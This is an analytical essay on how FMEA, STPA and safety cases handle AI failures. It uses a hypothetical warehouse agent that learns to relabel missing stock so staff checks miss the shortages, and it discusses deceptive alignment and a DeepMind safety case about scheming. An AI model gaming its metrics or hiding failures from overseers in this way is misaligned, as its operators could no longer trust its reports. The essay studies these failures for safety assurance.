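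Suppose the agent keeps learning from its results. Whenever staff find a false label, they restore the item, it counts as short, and the agent's score falls. False labels that staff miss keep the score up. The agent gradually favours those labels, perhaps by marking goods as "awaiting new packaging", a category staff never sample. It can do this without any plan to deceive, because the corrections have taught it which labels to avoid.

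The weekly check now catches almost nothing, so *D* should be 9 instead of 3. The RPN becomes 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, three times its previous value and about twice that of the stale feed. The action-priority table is even more sensitive to this judgement. Raising *D* from 3 to 9 moves the relabelling row from Low, the same rating as the feed, to High.

The occurrence score has a similar weakness. The team chose 2 because the records showed no relabelling, but the records would look the same if the agent had been relabelling goods undetected for months.

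The occurrence and detection scores work well for the price feed. Engineers can estimate them from past outages because watching a feed does not make its stalls harder to notice. A single score for each makes sense only if checking for a failure does not change how often it happens or how easy it is to detect. When an agent learns from the checks, both scores depend on which checks are in place and how long the agent has been learning from them, so a row scored in January may be wrong by June.

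*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar error in estimating the risk of phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so their next attempt is more likely to succeed. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

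The 2019 car handbook also has a supplement for systems that monitor themselves while in use. According to the corrections from the Japanese Standards Association, a team should give monitoring the worst rating, 10, if the system cannot detect a fault and respond before it leads to a hazard. This rating is closer to the warehouse's situation than a score for design tests. But it concerns whether monitoring is fast and reliable enough, and staff could inspect "discontinued" labels every hour and still miss goods that the agent had moved to another category.

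### Versions for AI

A defender of FMEA can reply that an analyst is free to list "pursues the wrong objective" as a failure mode and give it a 10 for detection. Touzet and colleagues give an illustrative row along these lines. The component is an AI system's "alignment mechanism", such as training in which people rate the system's answers. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its designers' aims while pursuing others. The cause is that training rewards answers that trick the raters, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. The paper describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, because the deception is by definition not obvious.

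The row shows that the format can hold a goal-directed failure, and its detection entry avoids the warehouse team's mistake. But to fit the failure in, the analyst has to treat the training method as a part and what the method produces as that part's malfunction. The analyst also has to know about deceptive alignment already, because the headings alone would not lead anyone to think of it, or of relabelled stock.

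Touzet and colleagues expect the row to receive an extreme score that would justify a large investment, but the old arithmetic might not produce one. If severity is 10 (catastrophic), occurrence is 2 (low) and detection is 10 (the worst score), the RPN is 200, less than the 216 that three 6s would give. The 2019 table would rate the same row High, so the choice of scoring method matters a good deal for failures that are rare, severe and hard to detect.

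Some adapted versions include less familiar failures in their categories. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents an "AI-FMEA" that connects failure modes to their causes, observable signals and controls. It covers failures that originate in data, models, tools, organisations, attacks and governance. For an AI agent, the analysis may add failures in planning and action, and for several agents working together, it can add failed communication and "emergent collective behavior". The relabelling agent's behaviour is close to shortcut learning, one of the model failures it includes, in which a model relies on a pattern that earned good results in training but is not what its designers wanted it to learn.

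These categories would give an analyst a reason to ask how the forecaster and the buying agent affect each other, which is an improvement over a list of parts. But some categories are much more specific than others. An engineer knows what to look for under "changes to a tool's interface", while "emergent collective behavior" could mean many things. The experiments on fault trees suggest that people will underrate a category that broad. The column for observable signals works best for failures that leave a signal, but the relabelling agent improves the signal that the company watches.

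Other adaptations stay closer to the list of parts. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* concludes that a machine-learning system fits very smoothly into an FMEA of a clinical process. Its simplified worksheet reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. The fit is smooth partly because the worksheet treats the model as a single component that gives a right or wrong answer. A stable model with proper inputs and working hardware could still have learned to predict the wrong thing, such as which patients doctors tend to test instead of which are ill, and none of the three causes describes that well.

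In 2022 Jamy Li and Mark Chignell adapted FMEA to assess the fairness of AI systems. Some fairness problems suit the format, since an analyst can enter "rejects more qualified applicants from one group" as a failure mode and look for causes in the training data. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends FMEA for finding ethical risks early in development, when they are cheaper to fix. It also says the method relies on experts' knowledge and cannot detect complex ethical failures at the level of the whole system. The second claim is probably too strong, since analysts can start from a system's overall functions, but every version discussed here does depend on experts.

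*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses FMEA to sort the alerts that monitors produce while AI agents are working, rather than to predict failures during design. It keeps severity and probability but replaces detection with scope, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. In a test of 220 runs on an early-stage system that audited synthetic documents, the sorting rules sent 243 findings, about one in 43, to human investigators and the other 10,210 to automatic tracking.

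The most consistent finding was a defect in how the system's stages fitted together, which appeared in every run. A monitor built to examine the system's structure found it, and the FMEA-based rules only ranked it afterwards. The researchers also planted errors in some documents, but the monitors' results for those documents looked no different from the results for clean ones. Dropping the detection score makes sense for sorting alerts, because a monitor has already detected whatever is in the queue. It also means that the sorting cannot prioritize errors the monitors miss, like the planted ones.

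## What different teams and different methods find in the same system

If a template with rows for parts leads engineers to focus on broken parts, a method organised around something else should lead them to other hazards. The main rival to FMEA is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe commands in a diagram of who or what controls what. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing it in the early 2000s, and researchers have since compared it with FMEA on car brakes, train doors, a radiotherapy machine and a nuclear shutdown system. In a separate hospital study, two teams did the same FMEA task, which gives some idea of how much lists differ between teams using the same template.

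### How STPA works

The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a problem with rental cars on ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The device worked as its designers intended, but the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. STPA is for finding problems like this one as well as ordinary breakdowns.

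In *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi and Thomas describe four steps, which can be illustrated with the warehouse's buying agent. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The warehouse might lose customers and money. Its hazards include a shelf without the goods customers want and a building full of goods nobody will buy. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "stock must not exceed what customers are likely to buy". They can do this before the designers have chosen any parts.

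They then draw a control diagram, with a box for each controller and arrows for the commands it sends and the information it receives. The managers set the agent's target and read reports of recorded shortages. The agent sends orders to suppliers and receives prices and a forecast. It can also change labels in the stock records. The diagram shows two loops that a list of parts would leave out. The agent's orders feed into the forecast it relies on, and its labels feed into the figures the managers use to judge it.

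In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order stock | Agent does not reorder goods that are running out | Agent orders more although customers are buying no more than before | Agent reorders only after the shelf is empty | Agent keeps raising its orders for weeks after a promotion |
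| Mark an item as discontinued | Agent keeps ordering an item that its supplier has dropped | Agent marks an item that is only missing | Agent marks an item before its last delivery arrives | Does not apply |

Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to causal scenarios, which explain how it could come about. They consider how the controller makes decisions, what information it has, and how a safe command could go wrong after the controller gives it. The agent might keep raising its orders because the forecast counts those orders as demand. It might mark missing goods as discontinued because the managers reward it for keeping recorded shortages low. Nothing has to break in either scenario. An FMEA team could write down both, but its worksheet would give the team less reason to look for them.

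The four kinds of unsafe command are also a template, and they apply only to commands that someone has drawn in the diagram. If the analysts had thought of the agent as a program that places orders, they would have left out its power to change labels and never found the relabelling problem. This could be a serious weakness for AI agents that write and run their own programs, because nobody can list in advance every command such an agent might give. A brake controller has far fewer possible commands. In a master's thesis, *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, Song (2012) warns that people who understand a system differently may draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

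### Two hospital teams with the same worksheet

In 2009, British researchers recruited staff from two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust to analyse how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each hospital's team had members from several professions and carried out its own FMEA. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

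Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. Together they found 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, so they shared 17 out of 83, or 20%. The researchers reported 17% because they divided by all 100 entries on the two lists, which counts the shared failures twice. The teams' scores also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have started by fixing different things.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the teams' work against other evidence. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards saw the same main steps that the teams had described. The researchers also sent the results to 56 staff who had turned down an invitation to join the teams, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out failures missing from the results, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the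 patient's weight.

Over three years, the trust's staff had reported 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs, and 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. These were the most commonly reported problem, and neither team had thought of them. An omitted dose is one of the simplest failures to record on an FMEA form, because a step in the process just doesn't happen. STPA's "not given" heading might have prompted the teams to consider it, but a colleague with the incident reports could have done so too.

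Shebl and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports are an imperfect check. They cite one study in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found in patients' records, and another in which staff reported 1% of prescribing errors. Omitted doses may be common in the database partly because they are easy to notice. Under-reporting also makes it hard to judge the teams' occurrence scores, which had little relation to how often staff had reported each failure.

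The teams' severity scores were mostly between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the staff who reported similar incidents had recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst that could happen, whereas the staff knew how each incident had turned out. Imagining the worst is reasonable in a safety analysis, so this difference seems less worrying than the missing doses.

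For a separate study, *Failure mode and effects analysis* (2012), Shebl, Franklin, Barber and colleagues interviewed 21 people who led work on medicines in British hospitals, 20 of them pharmacists. Most still spoke well of FMEA's structure and the way it brings different professions together. Others called it subjective and doubted its validity, and its demands on staff time seemed likely to limit its use. In their work on the two teams, Shebl and colleagues also see value in the meetings. They advise hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone, and argue that a team can discuss possible failures without scoring them. If they are right, some of the benefit credited to the template comes from having a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor discuss failures together.

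### FMEA and STPA on the same brakes

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. Another, who had not seen those results, analysed it with FMEA from the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time.

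The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. The authors count 30 distinct hazards and conclude that the methods "deliver similar analysis results". The totals are similar, but fewer than half of the individual hazards matched. In the authors' table, the overlap is 11 of 30 (37%) counting the matched STPA hazards or 13 of 30 (43%) counting the matched FMEA hazards, because the authors sometimes matched one broad STPA hazard to two narrower FMEA ones. The table also lists 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found, but the authors' diagram shows nine.

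Leveson and others have argued that older methods miss hazards that arise from interactions, so Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type. They published only percentages, but it is possible to work back to the numbers:

| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | Both methods (11) | FMEA only (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Software error | 8 | 8 | 5 |
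| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hazard can be of more than one type, so the columns add up to more than the totals in their headings. The FMEA analyst found three of the five interaction hazards, and the STPA analyst found all five. Critics of FMEA would expect this pattern, but the difference is only two hazards.

The FMEA and STPA analysts each found 15 component failures, although the authors report that FMEA identified more. They apparently compared percentages, since component failures made up 75% of the eight hazards that only FMEA found and 54% of the 11 that only STPA found. Both percentages come to six hazards. On this system, the STPA analyst found slightly more interaction hazards than the FMEA analyst and just as many component failures.

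Some of the differences between the lists look like effects of the templates. Three of the hazards that only the STPA analyst found involve a car braking unnecessarily, and all three came from considering a command given too early. The FMEA rows for the brakes mostly describe a brake or a signal that fails to work. But the FMEA also includes an operating system that performs badly and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. The STPA analyst missed both, perhaps because neither is a command in the braking system's control diagram.

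The FMEA scores in this study run from 1 to 5, and the paper defines a detectability score of 5 to mean that current checks are very likely to catch the cause. Multiplying by that score would give the highest priority to the faults that are easiest to catch. The worked example uses the usual direction, giving a fault a 4 because reviews and tests have only a 20–39% chance of catching it. The definition therefore seems to be a mistake in the text, not in the analysis, but it could mislead anyone who copies the method.

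Differences between the analysts are harder to discount. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience. With one person per method, nobody can tell whether a hazard is missing from a list because of the method or the person. The matching also depended partly on judgement. The STPA analyst made the first list of matches, and the FMEA analyst then added one more, which raised the lower overlap figure from 32% to 37%.

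### Comparing the two overlaps

If the template largely determined what analysts find, two teams with the same template should agree more than two people with different ones. The hospital and braking studies point the other way:

| Study | Templates | Hazards or failures listed | Distinct | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotics | FMEA and FMEA | 50 and 50 | 83 | 17 (20%) |
| Car braking | FMEA and STPA | 21 and 22 | 30 | 11 or 13 (37% or 43%) |

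The hospital teams filled in the same columns about the same two drugs, but 66 of the 83 failures appeared on only one list. This counts against a strong version of the claim that templates shape what engineers notice, in which engineers find whatever their form has room for and little else.

However, the comparison is too rough to show that people matter more than templates. Both analysts of the braking system worked from a diagram with a limited number of boxes, which limited how much their lists could differ. Giving a patient an antibiotic involves doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratories, and can go wrong in many more ways. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in the two hospitals' habits. And the overlap depends on how loosely researchers match the items. A researcher who counts "wrong dose prescribed" and "dose not adjusted for weight" as the same failure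 will report more agreement than one who counts them separately.

Teams that agree on little can also share a blind spot. If a template steered two teams entirely towards component faults, and each team found a random half of those faults and no emergent failures, their lists would differ a great deal, yet both teams would have missed the same kind of hazard for the same reason. The case of omitted doses shows that two teams can disagree about most things and still leave out the same important failure, although the template may not have been the cause. Researchers can't detect such a gap by comparing the teams' lists with each other, so they need another source, such as incident reports or hazards planted in advance.

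A better study would have several teams use each method on the same system, so that researchers could compare agreement within a method with agreement between methods. Sulaman and colleagues propose a similar study, with two or more teams of three or four analysts, each team trying one method.

### An experiment with students

The nearest thing to such a study is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The pairings rotated so that, across the groups, every method was used on every system. Before each task, the students had two hours of training. They then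 had up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software. A requirement is a rule the software must follow to avoid a hazard, so counting requirements is close to counting hazards, but not identical.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

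Groups using STPA found about 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA, but they also worked about 23% longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. The differences in the share of requirements and in time were both statistically significant. When a system could kill people, an extra 22 minutes is worth spending to get a longer list. But the result doesn't show how many more requirements the FMEA groups would have found if they had worked as long.

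Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share of requirements "recall", which normally means the proportion of all correct answers that someone finds. Here the three averages add up to exactly 100%, most likely because the researchers counted each repeated requirement again in the total. The alternative is that no two groups ever wrote down the same requirement, which is hard to believe. If repeats were counted, the figures give each method's share of the combined lists, and readers can't work out how much the lists overlapped or how many requirements every group missed.

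The measure of types may also have favoured STPA a little. The researchers based their categories partly on Leveson's own classification of how control can go wrong, and a method designed around those categories should cover more of them. Even so, STPA led FMEA by only 70% to 63% on this measure. The test of effectiveness is based on only nine group reports, three for each method, although 21 people took part. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and people with less knowledge may depend more on the prompts they are given.

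An older experiment offers more direct evidence that a format can shift attention between kinds of failure. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Stålhane and Sindre in 2007 compared FMEA with misuse cases, a format from software security for describing how people could misuse a system. Misuse cases worked better for failures in how users interact with a system, and FMEA worked better for failures in its inner workings. Each format helped most with what it puts in front of the analyst, as one would expect if templates guide attention.

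No group in either experiment worked from a blank page, so the results compare templates only with each other.

### When STPA's developers run the comparison

Leveson and Thomas make much stronger claims for STPA than the student experiment supports. They write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods had found and many more, while taking much less time and far fewer resources. But in the braking study, the FMEA analyst found eight hazards that the STPA analyst missed, and the Stuttgart students took longer with STPA, though that gap might close or reverse with trained analysts on a larger system.

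Developers of a method are often the first to test it, since few others know how to use it. But they are also more skilled with it, and they may choose systems and measures that suit it. Sulaman and colleagues observe that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had created STPA or helped develop it. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, lists the small amount of independent experience as one of STPA's potential weaknesses, with "independent" meaning work without a direct contribution from Leveson or her students.

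Yamaguchi and Thomas applied STPA to TomoTherapy, a machine that aims radiation at a tumour from many directions, and compared their results with an FMEA that another team had published in 2013 and 2015. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook. The pair report that STPA covered a broader range of causes, which shows why its supporters find the method convincing. But the FMEA was narrower partly by choice, because the other team had concentrated on human error in the hospital's workflow.

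The study's totals do not show which analysis was more complete. The STPA produced 99 unsafe control actions, and the paper reports 104 failure modes for the FMEA in one part and 74 in another. Consistent totals would not show this either, because unsafe control actions and failure modes are different units.

The treatment of a single error is more informative. The FMEA team had recorded that staff might fail to identify the patient correctly, with "lack of attention" as the cause and a risk priority number of 84. The team treated scores below 125 as acceptable. Yamaguchi and Thomas began instead with an operator who starts the machine while the wrong patient is on the table, and wrote five scenarios to explain it:

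- A patient with a similar name answers "yes" over the intercom, or the right patient answers and the wrong one then enters the room.
- The patient cannot hear the question, cannot speak or speaks another language.
- Nobody tells the operator about a last-minute change to the schedule.
- The operator assumes that a colleague has already checked, perhaps because of a shift change.
- A broken cable stops the intercom from working.

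These scenarios suggest fixes that "lack of attention" does not, such as locking the machine until staff scan a wristband that matches the treatment file. A good FMEA team could have listed the same five causes, since the worksheet has a column for them. But FMEA lets a team fill that column with two words, while STPA requires the analyst to explain what the operator believed and why.

Song's thesis found a smaller benefit from using a second method. Song applied STPA to one function of the shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, which already had an FMEA. STPA covered essentially everything in the original analysis and added hazards and causes, but the additions "were not significant" and did not affect the original report's conclusions. Other safety studies of the plant had already dealt with the new information. A second method is likely to add less at a plant like this,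 where several teams have already looked for hazards, than in an industry where only one analysis is done.

Song copied the STPA results into an FMEA worksheet to make the comparison easier, and they fitted. Failed interactions became failure modes, and causal factors became failure causes. This suggests that the questions analysts ask matter more than the table in which they record the answers. A regulator that requires an FMEA worksheet could in principle let engineers use STPA to fill it in.

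A blind trial, in which analysts don't know what there is to find, would deal with some of these problems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the American power industry, came close to running one. It had analysts apply several methods, including FMEA, fault trees and STPA, to a real nuclear plant design on which an accident had occurred, but the analysts did not know about the accident. According to Teikari, who cites the *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method by Leveson and colleagues, only STPA found a scenario for the accident.

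Hiding the accident was a good safeguard, because people who know how a system failed can easily trace the path backwards. But this was one accident, and the account comes from STPA's developers. The hospital study is another reason for caution, because most of the failures there appeared on only one team's list, even though both teams used FMEA. When several teams analyse a plant, only one may well find a particular scenario, whatever its method.

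EPRI seems to have found STPA persuasive. In its slides *Risk informed design* (Gibson, 2022), EPRI describes STPA as efficient and proven, cites several of its own workshops and experiments, and includes STPA's four steps in its methods for digital equipment. One of those methods, HAZCADS, combines STPA with fault trees because its developers had concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems. The eight hazards missing from the STPA list for the car brakes suggest the same.

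### STPA and AI systems

Researchers have begun to try these methods on AI, but have not yet run a comparison like the one on the car brakes. In 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Interviews like these can show whether people would accept a template, but not what they would find by using it.

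Rismani and two colleagues later adapted STPA into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, or PHASE. They worked through three cases, involving linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model, and found that STPA's main steps carried over with a few changes. Their analysis covers how a company develops an AI system as well as how the system operates. For the warehouse, the diagram would therefore include the people who chose the shortage score. An analyst would then have to consider how those people might set an unsafe target and what information they would need to realize they had. This is a more direct way to find a goal-directed failure than looking for a malfunction in the agent.

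In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for a frontier AI agent that its developer uses internally but does not fully trust. Mylius identified unsafe control actions, traced some of them to their causes, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This reasonably demonstrates that the method works on such a system. But no second analyst spent the same time on the sketch using FMEA or no template at all, so it is hard to know how many of those causes were found because of STPA and how many a careful person would have found just by taking another look.

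STPA has one clear advantage over an FMEA score for an agent that learns. The warehouse team's low detection score for relabelling became wrong once the agent learned which labels staff checked. STPA's control diagram shows those checks as an arrow carrying information back to the managers, and analysts have to consider how that information could become misleading. One possible answer is that the agent has changed its behaviour in response to the checks. The diagram does not supply this answer, so an analyst who has never heard of an AI system gaming its checks might write only "staff forget to check".

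Long lists of findings are a practical problem. The radiotherapy study identified 99 unsafe control actions for one machine, and Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking its findings. A developer preparing to release a general-purpose model to many kinds of user by a set date would need a way to choose which scenarios to investigate. Risk priority numbers are a poor way to choose, but dropping them leaves the choice to the analysts' judgement.

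## How a safety case steers the search for evidence

Engineers who fill in an FMEA worksheet or carry out an STPA look for ways a system could cause harm. A safety case instead starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and works down to the evidence for it. If a worksheet with a row for each part makes a team concentrate on parts, a document that opens with a claim of safety might make its writers concentrate on evidence that supports the claim, whatever kind of failure they have in mind.

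### From claim to evidence

A safety case has the shape of a tree. At the top is the claim that the developer wants to establish. Sub-claims support it, an argument explains why the sub-claims are enough, and each branch ends in evidence such as test results. The warehouse's managers might write this one for their buying agent:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Customers will rarely find a shelf empty while the agent does the buying |
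| Argument | Shelves stay full if the agent orders in time and suppliers deliver |
| Sub-claim about the agent | The agent orders in time |
| Evidence | Recorded shortages fell by 80% in a three-month trial |
| Sub-claim about suppliers | Suppliers deliver |
| Evidence | Last year, 98% of orders arrived within a week |

All of this evidence could be genuine and the top claim still false, if the agent has been relabelling missing goods as discontinued.

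A published template for the risk that criminals use an AI model in cyberattacks has the same structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quotes its top claim, that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two sub-claims are that the system would not make conventional attacks more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it could not do the harm. In a control argument, the system could do the harm but safeguards prevent it, and in a trustworthiness argument, it could but will not.

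### The pull of the top claim

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her objections and notes that the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, raised similar ones. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes and interpreting unclear evidence as support for it.

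The warehouse managers could show this bias without being dishonest. They need evidence that the agent orders in time, and they use the shortage figures because they already have them and the figures look good. Counting the goods on the shelves by hand would take days, and the case looks complete without it. An FMEA team has more reason to look for failures, because it would have to explain an empty worksheet, whereas a team writing a safety case can finish the document without finding anything wrong.

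*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes using this difference. Developers would build the safety argument on earlier results from fault trees, FMEA and STPA, which analysts produced while trying to show that hazards exist. This should help with the hazards those analysts found. It would not help with relabelled stock if nobody had listed it, and the developers would still decide whether their response to each hazard was good enough.

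Some defenders of safety cases accept Leveson's point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting that researchers have shown an unbiased safety case to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. "Impossible" seems too strong, since examples of biased cases cannot show that nobody could write an unbiased one.

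The bias may also spread to whoever reviews the case. In a 2014 mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators start to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld replied by asking why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect civil aviation's "DERs", the engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf.

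Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system meets its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, for instance because engineers missed a hazard or wrote a requirement that did not deal with it. Aviation's checkers may do well partly because they compare a design with existing requirements, whereas whoever writes a safety case also has to choose its claims. A reviewer who accepts those claims could check every piece of evidence and still miss a hazard that nobody wrote down.

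Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case should start by assuming the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. This rule is sensible for a reviewer, but it may strengthen the bias in a developer because it makes favourable evidence more valuable.

### Recording reasons for doubt

Assurance researchers, who study how to justify confidence in a system, have tried to make the search for contrary evidence part of the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask developers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the case, as seriously as they look for hazards. Some defeaters undercut the evidence by showing that it is too weak or irrelevant. In the warehouse example, the agent's power to change labels undercuts the shortage figures. Other defeaters rebut the claim directly, as a photograph of empty shelves would.

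Developers record each defeater, then either show that it is mistaken or address it by changing the system or the case. They may leave some doubts unresolved, as long as they have examined those doubts and consciously accepted them.

The method also requires developers to defend their lists. Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims in each step to guarantee the claim above them. The warehouse's argument meets that standard only with an extra claim, that late orders and failed deliveries are the only ways a shelf can end up empty. Once the managers have to write down and support this claim, someone may think of theft, damaged goods or false labels. But like the students in the car experiment, they may also think of nothing, and sign the claim believing it is true.

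Another requirement concerns evidence. It is not enough for evidence to fit a claim, because the same evidence might fit the opposite claim equally well. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if *C* were false:

weight = [P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)].

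Positive values support the claim, negative values count against it, and a value near zero means that the evidence cannot tell the two apart. Suppose an honest, competent buying agent would have an 80% chance of producing the fall in recorded shortages. The managers think that the only realistic alternative is a careless agent, which would have a 10% chance. The weight is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, which is strong support. Now suppose the realistic alternative is an agent that relabels missing goods. It would have a 95% chance of producing the same fall, because it can make the figures look however it likes. The weight becomes −0.15/1.75 = −0.09, and the managers' best evidence counts slightly against them. (The probabilities are invented.)

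In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numbers and would accept "low", "medium" or "high". The benefit comes from having to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. This question is useful for goal-directed failures because a system that pursues a measured target will often produce excellent measurements. The answer still depends on which alternative the managers can imagine.

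The most demanding part of the method is the counter-case, a complete safety case for the opposite conclusion. A warehouse team told to argue that customers will often find the shelves empty would have good reason to inspect the labels. Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for flaws in a developer's safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

They also calculated how much confidence a chain of claims can support. For a fragment of the cyberattack case with only seven components, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A reader who finds every step of a case convincing could therefore be much too confident in its conclusion. The calculation assumes that the components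 are independent and that all of them must hold. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise confidence in it.

Evidence that such methods work in practice is scarce. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that proposals for calculating confidence usually offer an example with a plausible result, not a controlled experiment or a historical study. Bloomfield and Rushby's paper, subtitled "A Manifesto", also relies on worked examples.

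### A case that assumes the wrong goal

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. It covered the company's internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and a new team later examined it from outside. As Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe it, the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has two premises:

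- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is operating.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind used published research and its own threat analysis to support the premise about what harm requires, and tests on simplified tasks to support the premise about Gemini.

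DeepMind made a goal-directed failure the main subject of this safety case, which counts against the claim that the format leads developers to ignore such failures. The company also published its tests so that others could use them, and Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses.

But the top claim still affects which evidence the developer needs. DeepMind grants that the model may have the wrong goal and argues that it could do little to pursue it. If the argument works, the conclusion holds whatever the model's goals are, so the developer avoids the harder problem of proving that those goals are right. The developer can also complete every branch of the argument without finding out how often the model pursues unintended goals or what prompts it to.

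The warehouse managers could make a similar argument by showing that the agent has no access to the stock labels. That would be a good reason not to worry about relabelling until someone gave the agent access, but the managers would then know nothing about what it was likely to do. The problem is worse for AI developers because, as the reviewers point out, they are working to improve some of the abilities that models must lack for the safety case to hold. Developers want a model to understand its situation, for example, because that makes it more useful.

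### Six outside reviewers

The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The closest work the reviewers knew of was by METR, a testing organisation that has reviewed risk reports from Anthropic.

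The reviewers used Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create that method, so the review is not an independent test of it. The reviewers also followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This counters the developer's bias with an opposite bias, so whether each fault is real matters more than how many they listed.

One fault that is hard to dispute is that DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so nobody could tell how much harm the top claim ruled out. In a separate paper, the company had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

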